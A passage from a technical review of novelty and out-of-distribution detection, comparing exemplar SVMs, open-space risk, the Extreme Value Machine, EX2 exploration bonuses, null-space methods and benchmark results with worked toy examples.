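|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| New view of the same object | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Unrelated object | (0, 3) | (0, 6) | 12 | 0.89 | 4.1 |

The new view scores 1, and the unrelated object scores 12, which is more than twice the exemplar's score. Any threshold that accepts the new view also accepts the unrelated object. The second feature varies little in the background, so it gets eight times the weight of the first. The new view happens to lack that feature, and the unrelated object has a lot of it.

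Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. This reduces the unrelated object's advantage, but its similarity is still higher than the new view's, 0.89 to 0.45. Mahalanobis distance gets the order right here, with the new view at 2 and the unrelated object at 4.1. Because the numbers are invented, they show that both errors are possible but not how common they are.

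### Open-space risk

The unrelated object could score even higher. At (0, 30) it would score 120. A linear detector accepts a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and most of that region is far from any training example. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call the danger open-space risk. They draw a large ball that contains the positive examples and the accepted region under study, then define the risk as

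(volume of accepted open space) / (volume of all accepted space)

where open space is the part of the ball far from the known data. For a half-space, the risk is roughly 1 − (r/R)ᵈ, where r is the radius of a ball around the training data, R is the radius of the larger ball and d is the number of features. With 3,100 features, making the larger ball just 1% wider brings the risk to within one part in ten trillion of its maximum, 1.

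Real images don't spread evenly through feature space, which makes that figure less alarming than it looks. Volume shows where a detector would make errors, but not how many inputs will fall there. Scheirer and colleagues assume that every label is equally likely far from the known data, and they present their formula as only one possible definition.

The shape of the accepted region matters more in a bank. Suppose all the background examples are at (0, 0) and four exemplars surround them at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Each detector's boundary is halfway between its exemplar and the background, at a distance of 1.5. Together the detectors accept everything outside a small square around the background, so the bank can flag an input as novel only if it resembles the background. A real bank may not enclose its background so completely.

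Scheirer and colleagues point out that a linear one-class SVM also accepts a half-space, so describing the detector as a one-class SVM doesn't remove the problem. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the accepted region, but most were developed for classifiers with many positive examples, so the results are indirect evidence about exemplar SVMs.

### Unit-length features

One remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1. All inputs then lie on a sphere, and a flat boundary cuts off a cap of limited size. *SphOR* (2025) takes this approach for neural networks, with a training method that places features on a sphere and encourages each class to occupy its own set of directions.

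Kobayashi scaled both the features and the weights of exemplar SVMs in this way. Every score is then a distance between −2 and 2, so he argued that calibration is unnecessary. On PASCAL VOC 2007 with HOG features, his uncalibrated detectors reached an mAP of 0.236 with pooling, slightly above the original system's 0.227. Without pooling, they reached 0.181, below the 0.198 of calibrated exemplar SVMs.

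Scaling also discards whatever information the length carried. In the first toy case, (10, 10) and the exemplar at (3, 3) become the same point, so the remote input gets a perfect-match score instead of an excessive one. This is harmless if length reflects only the contrast of an image, but if length separates known from unknown objects, no later step can recover that information.

### A second boundary

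Scheirer and colleagues' remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first. It accepts only inputs that fall between the two, so it rejects those that score too high as well as those that score too low. They trained it on photographs from Caltech-256 and tested it with unknown classes from ImageNet. It identified the target class significantly better than ordinary linear SVMs in nearly every comparison.

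Fragoso and colleagues built a one-class version and tested it on feature vectors of the 26 capital letters, training on one letter and treating the other 25 as novel. With a linear boundary, the second plane raised the median score from 0.02 to 0.14, which is still close to chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A slab is thin, but it extends infinitely. In the first toy case, a second boundary just beyond the exemplar would reject (10, 10) but still accept (20, −14), which has exactly the same score as the exemplar. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) makes the same objection, that the method doesn't bound the space belonging to a known class.

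The open-space risk of a slab inside a growing ball also approaches 1 under Scheirer and colleagues' definition. The definition divides by the volume of the accepted space, and as the ball grows, almost all of the slab inside it is far from the training data. Scheirer and colleagues argue that the risk is zero because the slab fills a vanishing share of the ball, but that argument divides by the volume of the ball instead.

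A single positive example also causes a problem for the 1-vs-set machine. The machine first places its boundaries so that they just contain the positive examples, and it measures later adjustments against the width of the slab between them. With one example that width is zero, so a designer would have to get it from somewhere else, such as validation images that match the example.

### Scores that fall with distance

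A more thorough remedy is to make the score fall in every direction as an input moves away from the known data. Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, call a score of this kind a compact abating probability. The Extreme Value Machine uses

score = exp(−(‖x − z‖ / λ)^κ)

The machine fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the half-distances between the stored example and its nearest negatives. The fit gives λ, which sets how far from the example the score stays high, and κ, which sets how sharply it drops. For the toy exemplar at (3, 3), the half-distances are about 1.8, 1.8 and 2.1. With rough values of λ = 2 and κ = 4, an input at (3, 2) scores 0.94, one at (1, 1) scores 0.02, and one at (10, 10) scores almost zero.

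This solves the problem of remote inputs but doesn't settle how far from its training example a detector should accept inputs. That distance depends on the negatives, not on how much the object varies. If a chair detector's negatives include a similar stool, the distance is short, and the detector may reject a view of the same chair's underside. If none of the negatives resemble the chair, the distance is long, and the detector may accept a novel object.

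The theory behind the Weibull distribution doesn't determine how many negatives to use either. Rudd and colleagues chose the number by testing and found that this choice accounted for most of the variation in performance. For letters described by 16 features, they used 75 negatives, or 0.5% of the training data. For ImageNet photographs described by 4,096 features, they used 33,998, which is about half of the first training batch and too many to be "extreme" values in the usual sense.

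Using a Weibull distribution doesn't guarantee a bounded region either. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, note that the Extreme Value Machine has a bounded region. The W-SVM, a related method, also has one because it first applies a separate one-class model. The PI-SVM, another related method, fits its Weibull distribution to SVM scores and can still accept inputs arbitrarily far away.

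They also proved a simple condition for SVMs that use a radial basis function, which replaces the inner product with a similarity that fades with distance:

K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

Far from all the training data, every similarity is close to zero and only the constant b remains. The accepted region is therefore bounded if b is negative and unbounded if b is positive.

For exemplar detectors, the condition is easy to work out when similarity fades so fast that every pair of training examples has a similarity near zero. With N background examples, b is then −(N − 1)/(N + 1), which is close to −1 for a large background set. The detector accepts an input when its similarity to the exemplar exceeds about ½, so the accepted region is a ball around the exemplar. This region is safe, but the background set no longer affects its shape, and the bank has become a memory bank with a fixed distance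 threshold.

### What depends on the features

A bounded region can still contain unrelated objects. If the two-feature example had another unrelated object at (1, 1), whitening would move it to (0.5, 2), which is 0.5 from the exemplar. The new view is 2 from the exemplar after whitening, so any distance threshold that accepts the new view also accepts this object.

Whitening doesn't reliably correct such a layout, because it uses only the background. It increases the weight of features that vary little there, which may not be the ones that distinguish novel objects from known ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested how much this matters for Mahalanobis distance, using four networks trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.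 But they needed the novel images to find those directions, and in one network the directions that helped with one set of novel images made detection worse on two others.

Sometimes the features lack the information needed to detect a novel input. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. They also trained linear classifiers on the features of both known and novel images, an advantage no real detector has, and even these couldn't fully separate the harder sets.

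*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives a theorem for a similar failure. Training can leave a network with features that vary almost entirely along the few directions that separate its classes. If novel inputs resemble known ones along those directions, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores barely separate the two. The theorem gives no useful limit on how well these scores work when the features vary evenly in all directions or when the novel inputs differ strongly along the class directions.

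The theorem doesn't cover exemplar SVMs, but they face the same basic limit, because every detector in the bank gives the same score to two inputs with identical features. If the features place the underside of a chair far from the stored side view, a detector whose score falls with distance will reject it, while a linear one may accept or reject it depending on the direction in which the features differ.

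## Models fitted to the input being judged

An input-fitted detector uses the new input as its positive example, and a wide separation from the stored data means the input is novel. For a linear detector, the formulas for a fixed bank also give the novelty score. The widest margin is half the distance from the input to the convex hull of the stored data. With the weights S⁻¹(x − m), the input's score relative to the stored data's mean m is its squared Mahalanobis distance from m. An input far from the stored data scores as novel on both measures. But if the stored data form two separate groups, an input in the empty space between them may lie inside the hull and close to the mean, so it would score as familiar on both. A more flexible classifier, such as the neural networks Fu and colleagues used in EX2, can avoid this mistake.

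### Rewarding an agent for rare states

In some reinforcement-learning tasks, rewards are so rare that a program, or agent, acting at random almost never finds one. A common remedy is to give the agent a bonus for reaching states (situations) it has rarely visited, such as 1/√N for a state visited N times. Counting visits works in a small grid world but not with camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. EX2 estimates how common a state is from how easily a classifier, called a discriminator, can separate it from earlier states.

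The program repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts for a while and collects a batch of states.
2. For each state in the batch, the program draws a sample of past states from a store and trains a discriminator to tell the new state from the sample.
3. The program evaluates each discriminator on its own exemplar and turns the output into a bonus.
4. The agent updates its behaviour using the task's rewards plus the bonuses, and the batch joins the store.

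A state that the agent visits often fills the store with copies of itself, and its bonus shrinks.

### From a classifier's output to a probability

Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is the exemplar, x\*. Half of its training data are copies of x\*, and half are past states, among which x\* occurs with probability P(x\*). Training maximises the average of log D(x) over the copies plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over the past states.

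Suppose that states can repeat exactly and that the discriminator can give each one any output it likes. The output at x\* then affects only

log D + P(x\*) log(1 − D)

This is greatest where its slope, 1/D − P(x\*)/(1 − D), is zero, which gives

D(x\*) = 1 / (1 + P(x\*))

The exemplar turns up in both halves of the training data, and the more often it turns up among the past states, the less certain the discriminator can be. Rearranging recovers the probability:

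P(x\*) = (1 − D(x\*)) / D(x\*)

If x\* makes up 1% of past states, P is 0.01 and D is 1/1.01, or about 0.990. If it makes up 25%, D is 1/1.25, or 0.800. D is 1 if x\* has never occurred and 0.5 if every past state is x\*. Fu and colleagues used −log P as the bonus in their experiments, which is about 4.6 when x\* makes up 1% of past states and 1.4 when it makes up 25%.

The correct values of the discriminator's output D for rare states all lie in a narrow range just below 1, so small errors in D matter most there. A state that makes up 0.1% of the store should get 0.999. If the discriminator outputs 0.995 instead, the formula gives a frequency five times the true one.

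The formula also measures how common an input is rather than whether it is on record. Suppose a garden camera has stored 10,000 pictures, one of which shows a hedgehog. An exact repeat of that picture would score 0.9999, while a badger the camera has never recorded would score 1. A fixed bank would hold a detector for the hedgehog and accept the repeat. An agent loses little by exploring a state it has seen only once, but a novelty detector that scores this way would raise false alarms for known objects that rarely appear.

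### Why continuous inputs need noise

With continuous features, an exact repeat has probability zero. A discriminator with unlimited capacity can then separate every exemplar from all past states, so D is 1 for every exemplar and the formula always gives a probability of zero.

Adding random noise to the exemplar during training turns it from a point into a small cloud that can overlap with past states. For noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, Fu and colleagues give the ideal output as

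D(x\*) = c / (c + P(x\*))

where c is the height of the noise distribution at its peak and P(x\*) is now a density, meaning probability per unit of volume. Since c is the same for every exemplar, (1 − D)/D is still proportional to the density.

Adding the same noise to the past states smooths the estimate further. The ideal output becomes

D(x\*) = 1 / (1 + s)

where s is the average of exp(−‖x\* − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) over the stored inputs xᵢ, and σ is the spread of the noise. This is kernel density estimation, a standard method that centres a bell curve on every stored point and averages their heights. The ideal discriminator therefore reports nothing except how far the input is from the stored data. A memory bank could compute the same score without training a classifier.

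The value of σ determines which inputs look familiar. Suppose a single feature describes each image, and a robot has stored three side views of a chair, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. The same chair seen from below has a value of 5, and a stool the robot has never seen has a value of −3.

| Noise, σ | D for a stored view, at 1 | D for the chair from below, at 5 | D for the stool, at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
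| 0.5 | 0.702 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.703 | 0.703 |

No value of σ separates the unseen view from the stool. Both look completely new when there is little noise and fairly familiar when there is a lot. They are equally far from the stored views, and noise that spreads evenly in all directions can't make changes of viewpoint look more familiar than changes of object.

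### Noise in a learned space

Adding noise to the pixels of an image mostly produces speckled pictures that don't look like real photographs. Fu and colleagues therefore added the noise in a latent space, where a neural network called an encoder represents each image as a short list of numbers, or code. The encoder gives a range of possible codes for each image, and the discriminator receives one drawn at random from that range.

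Training rewards accurate classification and penalises the encoder for passing on information about the image. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the range of codes departs from a fixed bell curve, the same for all images. To keep the penalty low, the encoder must blur every detail that doesn't help to distinguish the exemplar from past states. Fu and colleagues suggest that in a video game this might blur the positions of the player and other moving objects instead of individual pixels.

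Such noise can spread further in some directions than in others, as the chair example would require. But the encoder is trained only to tell exemplars from past states, and is never taught that a change of viewpoint is harmless. If viewpoint helps separate the exemplar from the stored images, training encourages the encoder to keep information about viewpoint.

The formula is also less reliable with a learned encoder, because (1 − D)/D is proportional to density only if the noise has the same peak height at every exemplar, and an encoder may blur one image more than another. Two equally rare inputs could then get different scores, which would make it harder to set a single threshold for a deployed detector.

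The discriminator's limits also provide some smoothing, because it gives the same output to states it can't distinguish. Fu and colleagues usually found this helpful, but they note that the effect is hard to quantify.

### One network in place of thousands of classifiers

Training a separate neural network for every state would be very expensive, so EX2 comes in two cheaper versions.

The amortised version trains one network that takes an exemplar and another state and estimates whether they match. The network carries over from one batch to the next, and a new exemplar doesn't need its own classifier. Fu and colleagues liken the network to a comparison operator, and it is closer to a learned measure of similarity than to a classifier fitted to a single example.

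The K-exemplar version of EX2 gives each discriminator K positive examples, taken from consecutive moments, and all the discriminators share every layer except the last. The ideal output for a state that makes up a fraction P of the store becomes 1/(1 + K·P), so a state that makes up 1% of the store gets 0.952 with K = 5 instead of 0.990 with K = 1. The experiments used K = 5 on three tasks and K = 1 on one, a swimming robot, which was the only task where EX2 had a separate output layer for each positive example.

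### A discriminator that can separate everything

A discriminator powerful enough to memorise its training data would separate even near-copies, so every new state would get a high bonus. One of the conference reviews published with the paper raised this possibility (NIPS, 2017). Fu and colleagues acknowledge that such overfitting is easy with high-dimensional inputs, especially in the amortised version. Too much noise causes the opposite problem, giving all states the same bonus.

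The weight on the KL penalty controls where EX2 falls between these extremes. Fu and colleagues found it important to tune this weight, and they used a rough search on each task to choose values ranging from 0.001 for one Atari game to 10 for the swimming robot. The designer of a deployed novelty detector would have to choose the weight without knowing which novel inputs will arrive. Held-out views of known objects could show when the smoothing is too weak. It would be harder to tell when the smoothing is too strong, since that depends on how closely the unknown objects resemble the known ones.

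### The exploration experiments

Fu and colleagues tested EX2 on seven tasks:

- In a two-dimensional maze, the agent gets a reward only near the goal.
- SparseHalfCheetah is a simulated running robot that gets no reward until it has covered a set distance.
- SwimmerGather is a snake-like robot that must collect green pellets and avoid red ones.
- Freeway, Frostbite and Venture are Atari video games.
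- The Doom task is a maze seen in the first person, built with the VizDoom software. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and must pass through eight rooms.

Every method used the learning algorithm TRPO. The "no bonus" column gives TRPO's scores with ordinary random exploration. VIME rewards an agent for observations that improve its model of the environment. Hashing compresses each state into a short code and counts the codes. The last column gives scores for ordinary kernel density estimation. Higher scores are better, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

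| Task | No bonus | EX2, amortised | EX2, K-exemplar | VIME | Hashing | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D maze | −175.6 | −132.2 | −104.2 | −135.5 | – | −117.5 |
| SparseHalfCheetah | 0 | 173.2 | 3.56 | 98.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SwimmerGather | 0 | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.258 | 0.098 |
| Freeway | 16.5 | 33.3 | – | – | 33.5 | – |
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 4,901 | – | – | 5,214 | – |
| Venture | 121 | 900 | – | – | 445 | – |
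| Doom maze | 0.250 | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.443 | 0.331 | 0.195 |

The amortised version beat random exploration on every task and did best on SparseHalfCheetah, Venture and the Doom maze. Hashing was slightly ahead on SwimmerGather, Freeway and Frostbite. In the 2D maze, dividing the floor into cells and counting visits scored −69.6, better than any method in the table, but this approach is practical only when a state consists of two or three numbers.

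In the Doom maze, both versions of EX2 scored above 0.7, while kernel density estimation scored below random exploration. With Gaussian noise, an ideal EX2 discriminator would also compute a kernel density estimate, so the two methods share the same density formula. EX2's advantage therefore probably comes from what its networks learned about the images and from where they applied the smoothing.

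The two versions of EX2 also differed greatly on SparseHalfCheetah, scoring 173.2 and 3.56. On SwimmerGather, the discriminators with one positive example each scored 0.228, close to the amortised network's 0.240. This suggests one positive example can be enough for a useful bonus, at least on a task whose states are 33 numbers rather than an image.

EX2 scored lower in a later comparison. *EMI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed a rival exploration method and reran EX2 as a baseline, averaging five runs per task. Sergey Levine is an author of both the EX2 and EMI papers.

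| Task | EX2, original | EX2, repeated | No bonus, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseHalfCheetah | 173.2 | 153.7 | 0 |
| SwimmerGather | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Freeway | 33.3 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| Frostbite | 4,901 | 3,387 | 2,034 |
| Venture | 900 | 589 | 263 |

EX2 still far outperformed random exploration on the two robot tasks, but its advantage on Freeway almost disappeared. On three games outside the original study, it scored slightly more than random exploration on Gravitar (550 against 508), less on Solaris (2,276 against 3,101), and zero on Montezuma's Revenge, as random exploration did.

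### From exploration to flagging inputs

These scores measure how well an agent performed its task, which depends on the learning algorithm and the size of the bonus as well as on the novelty estimates. Fu and colleagues did not label states as known or novel, so there is no AUROC or false-alarm rate for EX2. The most direct check on images is a few screens from early in training on Venture. EX2 gave the lowest novelty scores to the area where the agent spent most of its time, and the highest mostly to moments when it entered a room.

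An exploring agent can also tolerate errors that a deployed detector can't. If EX2 gives a familiar state too high a bonus, the agent wastes some time going back to it, but each visit adds copies of the state to the store and the bonus falls. A robot that stops for the underside of a chair will keep stopping for it unless someone adds that view to its stored data. Missed novelties also matter less to the agent, because it can reach its goal without noticing every new state on the way.

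The experiments show that a discriminator trained without class labels can give a useful measure of how rare raw images are, even when they come from a moving first-person camera. But all the states came from the environment the agent was learning in, so a high bonus for an unexplored room is weak evidence that the same method would flag a badger among images of foxes and cats.

### Later exploration methods

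Later researchers mostly replaced EX2's comparisons with a single network that scores any state directly. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) cite EX2 among the count-based methods but train no discriminators. They take a network with fixed random weights and train another network to reproduce its outputs on the states the agent has visited. The trained network's error is usually larger on unfamiliar states, so they use it as the bonus.

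Burda and colleagues also tested novelty more directly, using handwritten digits. They trained the imitating network on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on new images of the other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. They note that prediction errors can have causes besides novelty, such as randomness in the thing predicted or a failure of training. Their method removes the randomness because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same input.

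*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) describes random network distillation as the most popular exploration algorithm and omits EX2 from its review of count-based methods. Its own method assigns a list of random +1s and −1s to every visit and trains a network to predict the list from the state. For a state visited N times, the best prediction is the average of N random lists, and the average square of its entries is about 1/N. This value is 1 after one visit and about 0.25 after four.

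The coin-flipping network's output tends towards zero for a state very different from anything in its training data, so the state looks extremely familiar. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a count of about one. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses the coin-flipping network to encourage language models to explore during training.

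### Fitting a model to an image's neighbours

Outside reinforcement learning, Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues (2015), in *Local Novelty Detection in Multi-class Recognition Problems*, also trained a new model for every input. Their system finds the stored images most similar to the test image, fits a novelty detector to those neighbours alone, and uses it to score the test image. They reason that an image far from all known data must also be far from its nearest neighbours, so the rest of the data can be left out. Unlike EX2, this method uses the new input only to select the training images, not as a training example.

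Each local model uses a technique from Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues (2013), *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection*. It looks for directions in feature space along which all the training images of a class have exactly the same value, while different classes have different values. In symbols, a direction φ must satisfy

φᵀS_wφ = 0 and φᵀS_bφ > 0

where S_w records how much images vary within their classes and S_b how much the class averages differ. These directions make up the null space. With C classes there are C − 1 of them, provided that there are at least as many features as training images and that no image's features are a weighted sum of the others'. To meet this condition, the method uses a kernel, a similarity function that acts as an inner product in a space with many more features.

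Each known class shrinks to a single point in the null space. The novelty score is the distance from the new image's projection to the nearest of these points.

Suppose the training data contain two mugs, at (1, 2) and (3, 2), and two bowls, at (2, 5) and (6, 5). The second feature is 2 for every mug and 5 for every bowl, so it gives the null direction, and the method ignores the first feature. A new mug at (9, 2.3) is only 0.3 from the mugs' point, even though its first feature is far outside the stored mugs' range. An unknown object at (2, 3.5) is 1.5 from both the mugs' and the bowls' points, so it looks more novel. But an unknown object at (50, 2) has a distance of zero, because it differs from the mugs only in the first feature.

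If all the neighbours belong to one class, the local model has no other classes to compare. It instead finds a direction that separates the class from the origin, much as a one-class SVM does, and measures the distance along that direction.

The 2013 experiments used one null-space model fitted to all the training data. With five known classes from Caltech-256, its median AUROC was 72.5%, compared with 63.9% for ordinary SVMs that each separated one known class from the others. With ten known classes, the figures were 70.5% and 65.4%. The ordinary SVMs work somewhat like a fixed bank, with one detector per class instead of one per example. Bodesheim and colleagues observe that an object from an unknown class is not guaranteed to fall on the negative side of every SVM's boundary.

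### Results with local models

In the 2015 experiments, Bodesheim and colleagues chose equal numbers of known and unknown classes at random and averaged the results over 20 selections. They described each image by counting small visual patterns, a standard method before neural networks. They tried neighbourhoods of up to 750 images, and the table gives the best AUROC for each setting and the number of neighbours that produced it.

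| Known classes | Caltech-256 | Neighbours | ImageNet | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.5% | 350 | 66.2% | 250 |
| 20 | 67.9% | 750 | 58.8% | 550 |
| 30 | 64.5% | 700 | 57.5% | 750 |
| 40 | 62.9% | 650 | 55.2% | 750 |
| 50 | 62.1% | 650 | 55.9% | 750 |

The local models often beat a single model fitted to all the data, but even their best result with 50 ImageNet classes was not far above chance. With more known classes, an unknown object is more likely to resemble one of them, as with a larger fixed bank. These figures also somewhat overstate performance, because they use whichever neighbourhood size scored best on the test images. A designer would have to choose the size in advance, for example by holding out each known class in turn and treating it as novel.

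Scoring an image took less than a second with up to 700 neighbours and 5,000 training images. Training an exemplar SVM by Malisiewicz's method would take far too long to repeat for every new input.

Local models lost their advantage when neural networks supplied the features. In *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*, Perera and Patel (2019) compared local and global null-space models using features from a network they had fine-tuned on the known classes. They also tried a much simpler score, the network's highest output for any known class.

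| Dataset | Known classes | Local null space | Global null space | Highest class output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 128 | 71.2% | 74.3% | 82.7% |
| Birds | 100 | 82.0% | 89.1% | 93.1% |
| Dog breeds | 60 | 62.6% | 63.3% | 76.6% |
| Chinese fonts | 100 | 67.3% | 87.0% | 84.1% |

The global model beat the local one on all four datasets, and the simple score beat both on three of them. The network had already trained on ImageNet, the source of the dog photographs, so it may have seen some of the "novel" breeds. Null-space methods have remained in use with neural features, however. *ℓp-Norm Multiple Kernel One-Class Fisher Null-Space* (2020) combined features from seven networks and reported better results on Caltech-256 than several deep one-class methods.

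### Small neighbourhoods and single examples

With only 50 or 100 neighbours, the local models did worse on Caltech-256 and ImageNet than the global model and the one-class baselines. Bodesheim and colleagues explain that so few neighbours usually include only a handful of images from a small number of classes, too few to describe each class accurately.

The null-space method needs several images per class because it compares them to learn which differences to ignore. In the example, the two mugs show that the first feature can vary without changing what the object is. With only one image per class, no class has any internal variation, so S_w is zero and every direction passes the first test. The novelty score is then the distance to the nearest exemplar, measured along the directions in which the exemplars differ.

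An exemplar SVM is also trained on only one view of its object, so it lacks the same information. The poor results with small neighbourhoods are consistent with this being a serious limitation.

They don't test it directly, though. Even the smallest neighbourhoods had dozens of known images. The local models also discarded all the distant images, while an exemplar SVM can use millions of negatives. A direct test would keep the exemplar SVM's background set fixed and vary the number of positive examples.

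The effect also depended on the data. In a test with 100 known bird species, Bodesheim and colleagues took features from separate parts of each bird, such as the head and legs, and averaged one local model per part. This system reached an AUROC of 57.3% with 100 neighbours and 59.7% with 200, compared with 51.9% for the global model.

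## Experiments comparing exemplar methods with other out-of-distribution detectors

Nobody appears to have published a test of an exemplar-SVM bank against current OOD detectors. The closest substitute is the Extreme Value Machine, which also fits one model to each stored example and labels an input unknown when no model accepts it. Nearest-neighbour detectors are also closely related, because a bank of exemplar detectors computed by formula on whitened features performs a kind of nearest-neighbour search. Some newer methods use features from large pretrained networks to compare an input with a small set of exemplars or with one summary per class. Results for these methods give an idea of the performance an exemplar-SVM bank would have to beat.

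### Five standard detectors

All five start with a network trained to classify images. The network turns an image into a vector h of D features, and its last layer turns h into one score for each of the C known classes. These scores, z₁ to z_C, are called logits.

*Maximum softmax probability* converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

An input counts as novel if the largest class probability the classifier assigns it is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score as a baseline after finding that it tends to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for out-of-distribution ones.

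*Energy* uses the sum of the exponentials:

E = −log Σ exp(z_j)

A higher energy means that an image looks more novel. Energy can disagree with the largest softmax probability because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logits (2, 0, 0) and (8, 6, 6) both give a largest probability of 0.79, but their energies are −2.2 and −8.2, so the first image looks more novel by energy.

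*Mahalanobis distance* ignores the logits and measures how far the features are from the nearest class mean:

min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and V records how the features vary within classes.

*Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour* compares the input with stored training images. The detector usually scales every feature vector to length 1, sorts the stored images by their distance from the input, and reports the k-th distance. With k = 1, one odd stored image can make a novel input look familiar. A larger k reduces this risk but requires several similar images of each known object.

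*Virtual-logit matching* combines logits and features. The features of the training images vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The detector takes r, the part of h that lies outside those directions, and turns its length into a logit for an imaginary extra class:

v = α‖r‖

The constant α makes v as large, on average, as the largest real logit on the training images. The novelty score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

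exp(v) / (exp(v) + Σ exp(z_j))

This ranks inputs in the same order as E + v, so the method in effect adds a penalty for unusual features to the energy. If v is 3 for both images in the example above, the score is 0.68 for the first and 0.005 for the second.

None of the five methods uses negative examples of its own, although the classifier is trained to distinguish each class from the others. The table gives the approximate number of multiplications each method needs to score one input after the network has computed the features, where N is the number of stored images.

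| Detector | What it stores besides the network | Its own negatives | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Nothing | None | C |
| Energy | Nothing | None | C |
| Mahalanobis | C class means and a D × D matrix | None | C·D² |
| k-th nearest neighbour | N feature vectors | None | N·D |
| Virtual logit | The main directions and α | None | Up to D² |
| Extreme Value Machine | N feature vectors, with two numbers for each | Examples of other classes | N·D |
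| Exemplar-SVM bank | N weight vectors and constants | Background set | N·D |

ImageNet's standard training set has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images. With 2,048 features, a bank with one detector per image would need about 2.6 billion multiplications per input, the same as an exhaustive nearest-neighbour search. Mahalanobis distance would need 4.2 billion if computed directly from its formula, but whitening the features first cuts this to about 6 million.

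### The Extreme Value Machine on ImageNet

In their own ImageNet test, Rudd and colleagues compared the Extreme Value Machine with a detector that thresholds the distance to the nearest class mean. The Extreme Value Machine did better at every setting, with up to 200 known and 200 unknown classes. It could also drop a stored example as redundant if another of the same class gave it a score of at least 0.5. For the first 50 classes, this reduced the number of models from 64,817 to 16,309.

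A later test used stronger features and more rivals. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, trained ResNet-50 networks on selected ImageNet classes and tested them on images from unknown ones. The rivals included the largest logit, which behaves much like energy, and OpenMax, which models how far training images lie from their class mean. These are the AUROCs for networks trained only on known classes:

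| Known classes | Unknown classes | Maximum softmax | Largest logit | OpenMax | Extreme Value Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | Devices, vehicles, food and similar | 88.1% | 96.9% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Some hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals | 77.3% | 85.2% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| A mixture of groups | Other classes from similar groups | 80.1% | 83.6% | 81.0% | 81.5% |

The Extreme Value Machine beat maximum softmax in all three tests but lost in all three to the largest logit, which needs no stored examples. When the unknown classes resembled the known ones, all four methods scored within four points of each other.

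Bisgin and colleagues warn against relying on AUROC here. They also fixed the share of unknown images that a detector accepts and measured the share of known images it both accepts and labels correctly. In the dog-breed test, with 10% of unknown images accepted, the Extreme Value Machine accepted and correctly labeled 58.9% of known images, and maximum softmax 55.0%. With 0.1% accepted, the figures were 4.1% for the Extreme Value Machine, 7.7% for maximum softmax and 27.9% for OpenMax. Poor performance at strict thresholds would be a serious weakness in a fixed bank, where one stray match is enough to accept an input.

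They attribute this to the Extreme Value Machine's use of distances between known classes to infer how far each class extends, since those distances may be a poor guide to unknown classes. The method also needed tuning. Rudd and colleagues based each model on the distance to nearby negatives multiplied by 0.5, but the best multiplier in the new tests varied between 0.2 and 0.7 with no clear pattern. An exemplar SVM could use a background set far broader than the other known classes, which might help, but nobody has tested this.

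### Near and far novelties on standard benchmarks

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides novel inputs into two groups. Near-OOD images resemble the known classes in content or appearance, and far-OOD images differ more. For example, when the known classes come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

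Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this benchmark to test a method that scores an image's novelty depending on how much adding it would raise the diversity of each known class. The method measures diversity with the Vendi Score, which is 1 if all the feature vectors in a set of images are identical and equals the number of images if the vectors have nothing in common.

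Recomputing this exactly would be slow, so the method keeps only the main direction of each class, u_c, and a number, λ_c, for how strongly the class's images concentrate along it. After correcting for the size of the class, the increase in diversity is roughly

2 − 2(u_c · ĥ)² / λ_c

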